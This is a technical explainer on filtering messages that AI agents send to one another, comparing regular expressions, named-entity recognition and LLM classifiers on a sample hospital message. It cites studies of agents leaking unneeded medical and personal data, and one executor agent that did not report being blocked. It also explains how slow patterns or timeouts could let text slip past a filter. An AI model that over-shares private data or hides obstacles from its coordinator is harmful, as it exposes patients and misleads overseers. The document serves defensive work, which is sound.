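# Filtering what AI agents send to other agents: regular expressions, named-entity recognition and LLM classifiers

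## Messages between agents and the rules that block them

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) inside software that lets it act. The model plans a step, the software carries it out with a tool, and the model reads the result. This loop repeats until the task ends. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, defines a multi-agent system as two or more such agents, each able to affect what another does or knows. Two agents can share a file, call each other through a programming interface, or write to each other in plain English. Plain English is the hardest of these to filter, because a confidential fact can be worded in almost any way.

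An outbound filter checks an agent's message before it reaches the recipient. It looks for personal data, credentials such as passwords and keys, or confidential facts. It applies deny rules, which are conditions under which it blocks or alters a message. Developers test for these conditions with three techniques. A regular expression (regex) is a formal description of a set of strings, which software matches character by character. Named-entity recognition (NER) uses a model to label stretches of text by type, such as person or account number. An LLM classifier is a language model that is given a written policy and the message, and returns a verdict or a score.

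Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and agent startups in mid-2026 and found that few organisations deliberately connect agents to each other. Coding tools are an exception, since they start worker agents for parallel subtasks. Some customer-facing systems also have a router agent that hands a query to a specialist agent, usually with the full original context. Reid and colleagues reasonably see little room for miscommunication in that arrangement, but it is close to the worst one for confidentiality because the specialist gets everything the router had.

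### Why a delegation message carries too much

An agent delegates when it asks another agent to do part of its task. The agent handing out the work is often called the orchestrator or coordinator, and the one doing it the executor, worker or subagent. *SearchSwarm* (2026), a paper on research agents, describes delegation as both forwarding a task and judging what context the other agent needs to work independently. The delegator can give too little context or too much, and the two errors have very different consequences.

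A task fails when agents share too little context. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of search systems, describes an orchestrator that told an executor to fetch GDP growth figures from the World Bank's website. The site's policy against robots blocked the executor, which did not report this, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that hit the same obstacle. Unnecessary context does not stop a task from succeeding. For example, a booking still goes through when the request includes an unneeded diagnosis, so normal operation gives the agent no reason to leave the diagnosis out.

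Software defaults add to the surplus of shared information. In OpenAI's agent toolkit, an agent that receives a handoff sees the entire previous conversation unless the developer sets an input filter, according to the toolkit's documentation, *Handoffs*. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, similarly shows the receiving agent the whole message history except system messages by default, according to UK AISI's *Multi Agent*. A developer can instead expose an agent as a tool, in which case it sees a single input string. The automatic group chat in AG2, an open-source framework for building multi-agent systems, goes further and broadcasts every agent's messages to all the others, according to *Maris* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025).

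A forwarded history repeats the original text exactly, so an account number keeps its usual format. When the model composes a new message, it usually retells the task in its own words instead of copying the text. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) makes this point about delegation messages. This retelling can turn a diagnosis into a phrase that appears in no record.

The best-controlled figures on how often models share more than they should concern calls to tools rather than messages to agents. *ToolMinimize* (2026) reports results for three production models on 20 realistic tasks. Under the default prompt, 81 to 88% of tool calls contained at least one sensitive item that the task did not require. An explicit privacy instruction cut the rate from 81.5% to 36.0% for GPT-4o and from 87.5% to 50.0% for Claude, but only from 81.0% to 76.2% for Llama. GPT-4o is an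 old model, and newer ones may do better, but they can still include unnecessary sensitive details. In an example from *Capable but Careless* (2026), GPT-5.4 had to turn a to-do list into a short update for a brunch invitation, and it included a reminder to ask a dermatologist about a follow-up biopsy.

Agents can also leak private data in their messages to each other, even without an attacker. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that returned a clean appointment confirmation but included the patient's complete medical record in its message to a verification agent. Across the paper's benchmark, the leak rate was 68.8% for messages between agents and 27.2% for final outputs.

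### A message to test filters on

Suppose that a hospital's records agent sends the following to a scheduling agent:

> Please book John Smith, SSN 123-45-6789, on 555-0123. He has stopped his antiretrovirals and does not want his employer to know.

The scheduling agent is entitled only to the name and the phone number. It doesn't need the SSN (a US Social Security number) or anything in the second sentence. This message is the test case for each kind of filter below.

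Ogundoyin and Ikram sort sensitive values into three classes, all of which appear in the test message. Format-dependent values, such as identifiers and account numbers, have a recognisable shape. Value-dependent values, such as names and addresses, are sensitive because of what they contain and have no fixed shape. Contextual values, such as diagnoses and legal strategies, are sensitive only because of their meaning.

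| Part of the message | Class | May the scheduling agent have it? |
|---|---|---|
| John Smith | Value-dependent | Yes |
| SSN 123-45-6789 | Format-dependent | No |
| 555-0123 | Format-dependent | Yes |
| He has stopped his antiretrovirals | Contextual | No |
| He does not want his employer to know | Contextual | No |

The boundaries between categories are less sharp than they look in a table. *Mind the Gap* (2026), for instance, grades formats as rigid, semi-rigid or flexible, and rates phone numbers semi-rigid because people write them in many ways.

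The message is hard to filter for two reasons. First, a rule that removes all personal data would remove the name and phone number, which the booking requires. *Need to Know* (2026) argues that whether the delegated task requires an item matters more than whether the item is sensitive. Second, the message never names a disease, but it mentions antiretrovirals, and any recipient that knows they are the standard treatment for HIV can infer the disease. One typical way agents violate privacy, according to *PrivacyFlow* (2026), is to omit the protected fact but give the recipient enough context to deduce it.

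### Where the filter sits and what it can do

The filter sits between the sending agent and the recipient. SafeAI's *Agent Messaging*, the manual for a toolkit that includes such a filter, describes a single function call that handles the whole process. The function takes the text and the identities of the source and destination agents, scans the text for secrets and personal data, and tags what it finds. A policy engine then looks up which rule applies to those tags. The rule can allow the message, redact parts of it, block it, or require human approval. If no rule matches, the message goes through by default, so anything the scanner misses reaches the recipient.

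The filter's inputs identify only the sender and recipient, but whether the scheduling agent needs a phone number depends on its task. Whoever writes the policy therefore has to work out in advance what each recipient needs and write it into the rules for that pair of agents. Ogundoyin and Ikram design their own filter around this problem. It detects a sensitive value, determines whether the recipient may have it, and transforms it only if the recipient may not.

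A filter can take four actions, with quite different results for John Smith.

- **Block.** The message does not arrive, or a notice arrives in its place. The secrets are safe and nobody books the appointment.
- **Mask.** The filter replaces the forbidden stretch and leaves the rest alone. Masking the SSN gives "Please book John Smith, SSN REDACTED, on 555-0123", with the second sentence still in place unless the filter has marked that too.
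- **Rewrite.** A language model writes a new version, ideally "Please book John Smith on 555-0123".
- **Warn.** The message goes through unchanged and the system records the violation.

To mask text, a filter needs its span, meaning exactly where it starts and ends. Regex matches and entities labeled by an NER model both provide one. A classifier that returns "this message discloses health information" gives no location, so the filter can only block the message or have a model rewrite it. The model may then remove text that should stay, such as a phone number, along with the SSN.

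Developers have long used these filters on replies to users. *Secure agent inputs and outputs*, a chapter of the Agentic AI Lens, the design guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises them to filter everything an agent emits, including messages between agents, memory writes and audit logs. On its five-level maturity scale, a system that covers messages between agents inconsistently is at level two, and full coverage of outbound paths begins at level three. AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP02 Output filtering for sensitive information* explains that data can still leak through other paths if only the user-facing reply is filtered. AWS also warns against relying on the model to filter its own output. It recommends masking most sensitive data, blocking credentials and private keys, and logging the data type, action and destination for each decision.

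This is a vendor's advice, built around its own product (Amazon Bedrock Guardrails) and without measurements. The case for covering every path is still convincing, because the medical record was sent even though the confirmation was clean. Choosing the action is harder. AWS sets it by category of data, and a rule that masks phone numbers on every path would remove the one number the scheduling agent needs. AWS lists overly broad masking as a common mistake, because users who get degraded output start to work around the filter.

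### Characters, types and meanings

Granularity is the level at which a deny rule describes forbidden content. A rule can describe a pattern of characters, such as three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and four digits. It can describe a type of entity, such as any Social Security number or person's name. Or it can describe a meaning, such as anything that reveals the patient's health.

The levels correspond roughly to the classes of value. A rule about characters finds the SSN in any sentence, but it also matches a part number with the same format. A rule about types can find "John Smith", which no character pattern describes, but a list of types has no natural entry for "has stopped his antiretrovirals". Only a rule about meaning covers that phrase. Such a rule takes more work to write because, according to *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (2025), language models identify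 known types of personal data well but struggle to judge sensitivity in context without the relevant operational background.

Cui and colleagues avoid the need for detection by restricting agents to messages with predefined, typed fields. A policy can then mask the phone number field in anything sent to the supervisor. The researchers expect little loss of usefulness, because each agent in such a system has a specialised role. The software generates the message definitions from the agents' instructions and tool descriptions, so the developer doesn't have to write them by hand. But an agent can send only the kinds of message on its list, and a single free-text field for remarks would again let it mention the antiretrovirals.

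### Counting hits and misses

A filter can err by letting a secret through or by stopping a harmless message. A real set of labelled cases shows how to count both errors. Ogundoyin and Ikram had two domain experts label a sample of texts from multi-agent runs, which gave 32 leaks and 267 non-leaks, and compared the labels with the output of an LLM judge. The rates they report correspond to these counts:

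| | Judge raised an alarm | Judge raised no alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 30 | 2 | 32 |
| No leak | 3 | 264 | 267 |

Recall is the share of sensitive items that the filter catches, here 30 of 32, or 93.8%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 30 of 33, or 90.9%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless messages that the filter flags, 3 of 267, or 1.1%. Precision and FPR both depend on the same three false alarms, which make up 9.1% of the judge's 33 alarms but only 1.1% of the 267 harmless messages.

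These results are good for hard material, since exact matching had already settled the easy cases before the sample was drawn. With only 32 leaks, however, one more miss would have lowered recall by three percentage points. The judge could also compare each text with a known protected value, an advantage that a filter on live traffic often lacks.

### The choice as a developer meets it

AG2's *Safeguards* turns these distinctions into a few settings. A developer writes a policy as a list of rules, and each rule names a source, a destination, a method of checking and an action. A rule for the test message could look like this:

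```json
{
  "inter_agent_safeguards": {
    "agent_transitions": [
      {
        "message_source": "records_agent",
        "message_destination": "scheduling_agent",
        "check_method": "regex",
        "pattern": "\\d{3}-\\d{2}-\\d{4}",
        "action": "mask",
        "activation_message": "SSN removed"
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The pattern matches the format of an SSN. To filter by meaning instead, the developer changes `check_method` to `"llm"` and replaces the pattern with a `custom_prompt` that explains what to look for, or with a list of disallowed items such as `phone_number` and `ssn`. The available actions are block, mask and warning. Blocking replaces the content with a notice the developer chooses. When masking, AG2 replaces only the matching characters if the check uses a regex, but has a model rewrite the content with the sensitive parts replaced if it uses an LLM. The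 same schema covers traffic between agents and tools, models or users.

The John Smith example comes from AG2's own demonstration of a hospital system, in which a data analyst agent looks up patients, an outreach agent texts them and a planner coordinates. One rule masks phone numbers and SSNs in messages from the analyst to the planner, and neither appears in the planner's message history afterwards. The words "Here is the patient with condition diabetes" still get through because the pattern covers only numbers. The outreach agent's history also still contains both patients' SSNs, because the rule does not cover messages to that agent. AG2 notes that the outreach agent is supposed to receive patient information. It needs phone numbers to send texts, but it is hard to see why it would need SSNs.

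These safeguards belong to AG2 Classic, which now gets only critical and security fixes while development continues on version 1.0 and later, according to AG2's *Release History*. The schema still clearly shows the decision a developer has to make, partly because it has no setting for named-entity recognition, so a developer who wants to catch names has to use an LLM.

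## Regular expressions: matching the form of the text

The rule in AG2's format above uses the pattern `\d{3}-\d{2}-\d{4}`, where `\d` stands for any digit and the number in braces is how many digits to match. A regex engine compiles the pattern into an automaton, which is a set of states connected by transitions that each consume one character of the right kind. This pattern needs eleven characters, so it compiles to a chain of twelve states, and a stretch of text matches if it leads from the first state to the last.

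The engine tests the pattern from each position in the message in turn. In the test message, every attempt that starts on a letter fails immediately. The attempt that starts on the 1 of 123-45-6789 completes all eleven transitions, and the engine returns that number as the span. An attempt on the phone number matches 555-01, then fails because the pattern requires a second hyphen where the message has a 2.

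### Linear and backtracking engines

Each state in the SSN pattern has only one way forward, but other patterns let the same text follow several paths. *Regular Expression Denial of Service Induced by Backreferences* (Liu, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) describes the two algorithms that most engines use to handle these patterns. Thompson's algorithm reads the text once and keeps a list of every state the automaton could be in, so its running time grows linearly with the length of the text. Spencer's algorithm follows one path at a time and backtracks to the last choice when that path fails, so its worst-case running time is exponential.

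*SoK* (Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on the problem, gives the example `(aa*)*`, which means one or more a's, repeated any number of times. If a backtracking engine has to match the whole of a string of thirty a's followed by a b, the b makes a match impossible, but the engine fails only after testing every way to divide the a's into groups. A run of n a's can be divided in 2^(n−1) ways, which is about 537 million for thirty, and each further a doubles the number. The pattern `a*a*` slows the engine less because it only has to choose where the first group ends, so the time grows with the square of the length.

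In a regular expression denial of service (ReDoS) attack, an attacker exploits this slowdown by sending text that keeps the engine busy. Developers can write vulnerable patterns by accident. For example, `(\d+-?)+X` matches account numbers that consist of digits with optional hyphens and a final X, but a long run of digits with no X after it causes the same slowdown. The pattern `(\d-?)+X` matches exactly the same strings but avoids the problem because it allows only one way to divide the digits.

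Slow regular expressions took Stack Overflow down for 34 minutes in 2016 and Cloudflare for 27 minutes in 2019. Neither outage involved an attacker, and Bhuiyan and colleagues knew of no publicly described attack that had used regular expression denial of service (ReDoS). For an outbound filter, ReDoS is therefore mainly a reliability risk. But agents quote web pages and emails in their messages, so an outsider can sometimes choose the text that reaches the filter.

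The simplest protection is a linear engine. Bhuiyan and colleagues reviewed nine languages and rated Go and Rust safe and six others partly safe. They rated Python, the language of AG2's examples, not safe because its standard engine had neither a defence nor a timeout. Linear engines lack some features, such as backreferences, which require a later part of the text to repeat an earlier part, but patterns for personal data rarely need them.

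The other option is a time limit. Groovy, a language that runs on the Java platform, has a wrapper that checks the time as the regex engine reads characters and raises an error once a deadline has passed. Liu and colleagues built inputs that pushed the engine of Snort, a network intrusion detector, to a matching limit, so that the engine abandoned the rule and Snort raised no alert. An outbound filter that lets a message through after a timeout can be evaded in the same way, so it should block the message instead.

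### Word boundaries

The bare SSN pattern also matches inside longer strings, such as the middle of 88123-45-67890. Developers prevent this with `\b`, which matches a position that has a word character (a letter, digit or underscore) on exactly one side. `\b\d{3}-\d{2}-\d{4}\b` does not match the longer number, but it still matches part of the part number A-123-45-6789, because a hyphen is not a word character.

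Boundaries can also cause misses. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, tested 24 rules from her own credential scanner. She generated keys from each rule's regex and placed them in twelve contexts, such as a quoted assignment, a web address or a list, with 120 samples per rule in each context. In ten of the contexts, the right rule fired at least 99.76% of the time. Five of the rules allow a key to end in a hyphen, but they fired on only 52.33% of the samples with such keys.

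The cause was a `\b` at the end of each of the five rules. If a key ends in a hyphen and a quotation mark or space follows, neither side is a word character, so there is no word boundary and the match fails. Two of the rules require a fixed number of characters and missed every such key. The other three set only a minimum length, so the engine could usually backtrack and match all but the last character of the key. A filter that masks this match would leave that character in the message. Mishra calculates that the scanner silently misses one in 64 keys for SendGrid, an email service, assuming every allowed final character is equally likely.

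Her first fix required the next character to be neither a word character nor a hyphen. That corrected the original fault, but the two fixed-length rules now missed keys followed directly by a hyphen, which they had caught before. Her second version, `(?![A-Za-z0-9_])`, forbids only a word character next and passed both tests. It uses a lookahead, which tests the following text without consuming it. Linear engines generally don't support lookaheads, so a developer using such an engine has to check the next character in ordinary code.

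Gitleaks, a widely used open-source scanner, has a different boundary problem. In version 8.21.2, many of its rules accept a key only if it is followed by a character from a short list, which doesn't include the comma or the closing parenthesis. Mishra found that Gitleaks detected nine key types but missed six of them entirely when the key appeared as a function argument. A comma can also follow a key in an ordinary English sentence, so this fault would matter in messages between agents.

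### Narrow and broad patterns for nine digits

People also write SSNs with spaces or with no separators at all. A developer who wants to catch those forms can make the hyphens optional:

```
narrow:  \b\d{3}-\d{2}-\d{4}\b
broad:   \b\d{3}[- ]?\d{2}[- ]?\d{4}\b
```

| Text | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| SSN 123-45-6789 | Match | Match |
| SSN 123456789 | Miss | Match |
| SSN 123 45 6789 | Miss | Match |
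| Order 400718265 | No match | False alarm |
| Part 123-45-6789 | False alarm | False alarm |

The broad pattern catches two more ways of writing the number, but it also flags every nine-digit order number. That might be acceptable in a hospital's messages, but in a warehouse's messages the filter would mask order numbers that the agents need for their work.

A context word can reduce the false alarms. The following pattern accepts the broad form only if "SSN" or "social security" comes shortly before it, in upper or lower case:

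```
(?i)\b(?:ssn|social security)\D{0,20}(\d{3}[- ]?\d{2}[- ]?\d{4})\b
```

`\D{0,20}` allows up to twenty non-digit characters between the words and the number. The pattern catches "SSN 123456789" and ignores the order, but it misses "his social is 123456789". A developer can run it alongside the narrow pattern, so that the hyphenated form triggers the filter anywhere and the other forms only after a label.

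The résumé filter in *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses context in this way. It treats a date as a date of birth only if it follows "DOB" or "Date of birth", so it leaves years of employment in place. It accepts a ZIP code only after a two-letter state code and replaces only the digits, so "TN 38103" keeps its "TN". These rules suit documents with labelled fields but are weaker on free text, where a writer can leave the label out.

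### AG2's hospital patterns

The hospital example in AG2's documentation relies on labels too. It prints this pattern for messages from the data analyst to the planner:

```
(phone:\\s*\\d{3}-\\d{4})|(ssn:\\s*\\d{3}-\\d{2}-\\d{4})
```

The vertical bar separates two alternatives, and `\s*` is meant to allow spaces. The doubled backslashes are a mistake, because the example uses a Python raw string, in which Python leaves every backslash unchanged. A regex engine reads two backslashes as one literal backslash, so the printed pattern requires backslashes and letter d's after "phone:", which no phone number contains. Doubled backslashes are correct in a JSON policy, because JSON uses the backslash for its own escape codes.

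Most likely, someone copied the JSON style, with its doubled backslashes, into Python. The web page is unlikely to have doubled them when displaying the code, since the line break `\n` in the same example has a single backslash. AG2's log shows a match on "phone: 555-0123", which the printed pattern could not have produced. The runnable demo by Cui and colleagues has single backslashes in its policy. A developer who pastes the printed version gets a rule that loads without an error but never matches a real number.

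With single backslashes, the pattern works on the labelled records in AG2's example, but it finds nothing in the test message. "On 555-0123" has no label, and "SSN 123-45-6789" has no colon. Labels are often lost when a record is retold rather than forwarded. The pattern even misses "phone: 412-555-7310", because it allows only seven digits after the label, and US phone numbers with an area code have ten. It also doesn't cover the name, age or condition.

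Cui and colleagues leave the labels out of their demo's policy:

```
(\s*\d{3}-\d{4})|(\s*\d{3}-\d{2}-\d{4})
```

This version catches the SSN in the test message, but it also masks the phone number that the scheduling agent needs. Masking the phone number was not an error in the demo, because the demo's planner needs neither number. The lack of word boundaries is a weakness, though. The pattern matches 103-4821 inside the ZIP code 38103-4821 and masks only the last seven digits of 412-555-7310, which leaves the area code in the message.

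The demo also prints a sample masking rule that it does not run. With the backslashes corrected, the rule's pattern is `Patient P\d+.*Name:|phone|555-|\b\d{3}-\d{4}\b`. On the record "Patient P12345: Name: John Smith, Age: 35, phone: 555-0123", it removes everything through "Name:", the word "phone" and the characters "555-", but leaves the name, the age and the digits 0123. The engine tries the alternatives from left to right, so it matches "555-" before trying the pattern for the full phone number. The same pattern would be adequate for blocking, where any match stops the whole message, but masking requires matches that cover the entire secret.

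The patterns give these results on the test message:

| Pattern | SSN (should go) | Phone number (should stay) | Second sentence (should go) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pattern, as printed | Missed | Kept | Missed |
| Labelled pattern, single backslashes | Missed | Kept | Missed |
| Unlabelled pattern from the demo | Masked | Masked | Missed |
| Narrow nine-digit pattern | Masked | Kept | Missed |
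| Broad nine-digit pattern | Masked | Kept | Missed |

A developer could catch the second sentence by adding the word "antiretrovirals" to the rules, but the sending model could just as easily have written "his HIV medication". For a word list to work, the developer would have to anticipate every such wording.

### Checksums

Some numbers contain a digit that software can calculate from the others. Payment cards use the Luhn check. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The total must be a multiple of 10. Aegis' *PII Detection and Masking for AI Agents*, the documentation of a filter for agents, uses 4532015112830366 as a sample card number, which works out as follows:

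| Digit | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value added | 8 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The values add up to 50, so the number passes. If the last digit were a 7, the total would be 51 and the number would fail.

Only one random number in ten passes the check, so it removes about 90% of the false alarms that random long numbers would cause. The filter in *safety policies*, the manual page of another agent framework, applies the check to any candidate with 13 to 19 digits. The check slightly lowers recall, because a card number with one mistyped digit fails it and goes through unmasked, even though a recipient might guess the right digit. International bank account numbers (IBANs) have a stricter check based on division by 97. SSNs have no check digit, so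 rules for them depend heavily on hyphens and labels.

### Prefixes and entropy for keys

Many companies start their API keys, the passwords that programs use, with fixed characters. Amazon's access keys can start with AKIA, and SendGrid's start with "SG." followed by a block of 22 characters and a block of 43. A pattern that requires the prefix, the permitted characters and the length rarely matches text that isn't a key.

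Other keys have no such mark. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), a test of scanners on credentials from live web applications, lists subscription keys for one Microsoft service that consist of 32 hexadecimal characters. MD5 hashes, a common type of file fingerprint, have the same format, so a rule for the keys also flags the hashes.

For keys with no known format, scanners measure entropy, or how unpredictable the characters are. The entropy per character is the sum of −p·log₂(p) over each distinct character, where p is that character's share of the string. The word "appointment" scores 2.9 bits, while a string of twenty different characters scores 4.3. Scanners flag long strings whose entropy exceeds a threshold.

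This both flags harmless strings and misses real secrets. In Mishra's test, the entropy rule flagged a harmless constant that listed the characters allowed in web addresses. The rule only matched strings that were in quotation marks and contained no dots, so it could not catch the SendGrid keys that the main rule missed, and it would miss a key that an agent writes into a sentence without quotation marks. Passwords that people choose are even harder to detect, since one like "summer2024" has low entropy and no prefix.

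### How well credential scanners perform

Published tests of these rules mostly use source code, where developers often leave credentials by mistake. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) compared nine scanners and found none with both high precision and high recall. GitHub's scanner had the best precision, at 75%, but its recall was 6%. SpectralOps reached 68% recall with 1% precision, so 99 of every 100 alarms were false. Gitleaks had 46% precision, and five of the nine tools had precision below 7%.

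Results were similar for database passwords. *AssetHarvester* (2024) reports that all nine existing tools had less than 50% precision and less than 41% recall on them. It attributes the low precision to overly general patterns, and notes that tools also discard real secrets because of their entropy score. GitHub's scanner found no database passwords because it had no patterns for them. The AssetHarvester tool, which looks for a password together with the database it opens, reached 92% precision and 90% recall. Its developers ran the comparison, so the size of its lead deserves some caution, but GitHub's scanner lacked the patterns regardless of who ran the test.

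*Secrets That Survive Everything* tested May 2026 versions of scanning tools on 194 credentials, after adding six rules for common key formats to the scanners that accept custom rules. The weakest tool, Cariddi, found two of the 194. Cariddi is mainly a web crawler and did not get the extra rules, so its result shows how little a tool can detect when pattern matching is a side feature, not what a dedicated scanner can do.

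Mishra reports much better figures, but she generated her test keys from patterns, so the figures measure whether a scanner has a rule for a key's format. On 400 artificial keys of ten types, her own scanner had 100% recall, Gitleaks had 80 or 90% depending on how she built the keys, and TruffleHog, another popular scanner, had 60%. Her scanner raised 17 false alarms on 700 harmless lines, and the other two raised none. Mishra acknowledges that ten types are too few to rank the tools and withdraws her ranking.

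Her test on 292,527 lines of real code shows how much the results depend on the text chosen. Her scanner raised the fewest alarms, ten, and all were false. Six came from a template for a database address in documentation. Gitleaks and TruffleHog raised about six times as many, but most of those came from her own project, which is full of sample keys. On the other three projects, her scanner raised 10 alarms, Gitleaks 12 and TruffleHog 27.

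TruffleHog's recall was 60% because it reports an Amazon access key only when the matching secret key is nearby. Its detection of these keys rose from 0 to 100% once Mishra supplied both. This rule reduces false alarms in code, but a filter that applied it to one message at a time would miss an agent that sends the two keys in separate messages.

These percentages do not apply directly to messages between agents, which contain fewer code constants but also fewer quotation marks and labels. Still, they suggest that a filter's recall for a credential depends mostly on whether someone has written a rule for that type of credential.

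### Values the system already knows

Sometimes the system already has the secret on record. The records agent got John Smith's SSN from a database, so the filter can look up the same record and search the message for that exact number. This needs no general pattern, and an order number triggers the filter only if it is identical to the SSN. If the filter removes spaces and hyphens from both the stored number and the message before comparing them, it also catches the SSN written as 123456789.

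Yashwant and colleagues apply this method to names. Their filter is given the name of the résumé's owner and searches for the full name and each part of at least two characters, ignoring case. It finds "ANDRE KOWALCZYK" in a heading and "Andre" in the summary. It cannot find Greta Fontaine, who is listed as a reference, because her name is not in the system. In their test, the filter, with its seven patterns, caught 88.9% of the personal details and missed only names like hers.

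Short names can match common words. If a patient is called Will May, a filter that ignores case would remove "will" and "may" from ordinary sentences. The known values also need protection, since a filter that holds every patient's SSN is an attractive target. A developer can reduce that risk by loading only the records that the agent has opened for the current task.

### Upkeep and the case for regex

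Patterns have to suit local formats and be updated when formats change. The seven from Yashwant and colleagues fit US formats, and the researchers note that a project in India would need its own patterns for local phone numbers and for PAN (tax) and Aadhaar (identity) numbers. Mishra's scanner has a rule named "OpenAI API Key (new)", which somebody had to add when the key format changed. Until such a rule is added, a scanner can miss the new keys without any sign that something is wrong.

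Testing takes little time but needs care. All the faulty rules Mishra found had passed their projects' own tests, because those tests always put the key in the same kind of context. Her full set of contexts ran in under twenty seconds. In an early version, she had named the variable in her samples SECRET, and the scanner appeared to catch everything because a general rule matched that word and hid the failures of the specific rules. A developer who tests a filter with messages like "the secret key is ..." can make the same mistake.

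The main advantage of regex is that the same rule always gives the same result on the same text. A developer can save a message the filter missed, correct the pattern and confirm that the filter now catches it. Anyone can also inspect the rules, which is how Mishra traced the Gitleaks fault to a single list of characters in a public file. AG2 recommends regex for known patterns such as phone and Social Security numbers, where these advantages matter most.

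Regex also needs no model. Traefik's *Content Guard*, the manual for a filter that offers both regex and named-entity recognition, lists having no external dependencies as a benefit of the filter's regex engine. The check takes well under a millisecond on a short text. It runs inside the developer's own software, so the filter can check a message for an SSN without sending the message to another company.

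## Named-entity recognition: labelling names and identifiers

A pattern that matches any two capitalised words would find "John Smith", but it would also mask job titles, companies and places, as Yashwant and colleagues point out. Readers tell these apart by context, and NER models learn to do something similar from text in which annotators have labelled each name, address or number by type.

### From tokens to spans

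The software first splits the message into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A neural network called an encoder then turns each token into a list of numbers that depends on the tokens on both sides of it. The later tokens matter because the words that show what a name refers to often come after it. For example, the words after "Jordan" show that it is a person in "Jordan called the clinic" and a country in "Jordan borders Syria".

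A final layer gives each token a score for every possible label. In the common BIO scheme, B marks the beginning of an entity, I marks a token inside it, and O marks everything outside. The first sentence of the test message should come out like this:

| Token | Label |
|---|---|
| Please | O |
| book | O |
| John | B-PERSON |
| Smith | I-PERSON |
| , | O |
| SSN | O |
| 123-45-6789 | B-SSN |
| , | O |
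| on | O |
| 555-0123 | B-PHONE |
| . | O |

Every token in the second sentence gets an O. Most tokenisers would split the two numbers into several pieces, so I-SSN labels would follow a B-SSN. The software then joins each B to the I labels that follow and finds where that stretch starts and ends in the original text. For "John Smith", it returns the type PERSON and the character range from 12 up to but not including 22, counting from zero.

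OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a free model for finding personal data and credentials, uses a finer scheme with two more tags, E for the last token of an entity and S for a single-token entity. The model has eight entity types with four tags each, plus O, so it gives each token 33 scores (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026, *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*).

Picking the best label for each token separately can give an invalid sequence. Suppose that "John" scores 0.50 for B-PERSON and 0.45 for S-PERSON, while "Smith" scores 0.40 for S-PERSON and 0.38 for E-PERSON. The highest-scoring labels are B and S, but an entity that begins has to end before another can start. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best sequence among the valid ones. B followed by E scores 0.50 × 0.38 = 0.19, and S followed by S scores 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18, so the filter gets one span, "John Smith", rather than two.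 Privacy Filter's decoder adds six adjustable settings to these scores. A developer can use them to make entities easier to start and continue, which raises recall, or harder, which raises precision.

### Fixed labels and labels chosen at run time

A model with fixed labels can only mark the types it learned in training. The open-source language-processing library spaCy has a large English model, en_core_web_lg, that marks general types such as people, organisations and places. The model has no type for SSNs or phone numbers, so filters mostly use it for names.

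Privacy Filter's labels are fixed too, but OpenAI chose them for privacy: people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. The first seven apply only to values linked to a private person or a private account, so a company's switchboard number should pass. *RedactionBench* (2026), a benchmark for redaction tools, notes that users cannot configure the labels, and a developer who needs another label has to train the model further. The model has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million of them on each token. It can run on a laptop, so the messages can stay on the developer's machines.

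GLiNER models take the names of the labels as input along with the text, so a developer can switch from "medication" to "case number" without retraining the model. GLiNER2 also accepts a plain-language description of each label (Hsu and Berlin, 2026, *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*). Popular versions process the labels again with every message, so longer descriptions make every check slower. One variant of *GLiNER Guard* (2026), a GLiNER model for safety and privacy, avoids this by processing the labels once and storing the result. Hsu and Berlin note that the deployed system still leaves phone and tax numbers to rules.

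Each tool has these entity types for the parts of the test message. Presidio, an open-source framework from Microsoft, combines spaCy with rules.

| Part of the message | spaCy | Presidio | GLiNER, with suitable labels | Privacy Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Smith | Person | Person | "person name" | Private person |
| 123-45-6789 | None | US SSN | "social security number" | Account number |
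| 555-0123 | None | Phone number | "phone number" | Private phone |
| antiretrovirals | None | None | "medication" | None |
| does not want his employer to know | None | None | None | None |

The model might miss a value even if the table lists a type for it. If it found the values, a policy that masks SSNs and lets names and phone numbers through would handle the first sentence correctly. With Privacy Filter, the policy would have to mask all account numbers, because de Bourcy and colleagues put SSNs in the same class as bank and card numbers.

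The filter also can't determine from an entity's type whose name it has found. If the message also named John Smith's brother, the model would label both men as people, although the scheduling agent needs only one name. If a GLiNER model masks "antiretrovirals", the message still reads "He has stopped his MEDICATION and does not want his employer to know". The disease is harder to guess, but the recipient still learns that the patient has stopped a treatment and is hiding it.

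When labels can be chosen freely, a model can also find the right span but give it the wrong type. In Hsu and Berlin's tests, a GLiNER2 model labelled the driver's licence number IP8QGH7J85 as an IP address, even though the surrounding French sentence identified it as a licence number. A GLiNER model from NVIDIA labelled a Hindi speaker's income tax number as a bank routing code. A filter that masks every type would still remove both numbers, but one that blocks tax numbers and only logs routing codes would let the tax number through.

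### Presidio mixes rules with a model

Presidio, which published tests often list as an NER system, combines NER with regular expressions. *Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026) describes several recognisers that run over the same text. Some use regular expressions to find emails, card numbers, bank accounts and SSNs, and return a score of 0.85 or 1.0 depending on whether a checksum confirms the match. Another uses spaCy to find names. Presidio collects the spans, drops those below a minimum score, and replaces the rest with placeholders. Its recall therefore reflects the regular expressions on emails and spaCy on names.

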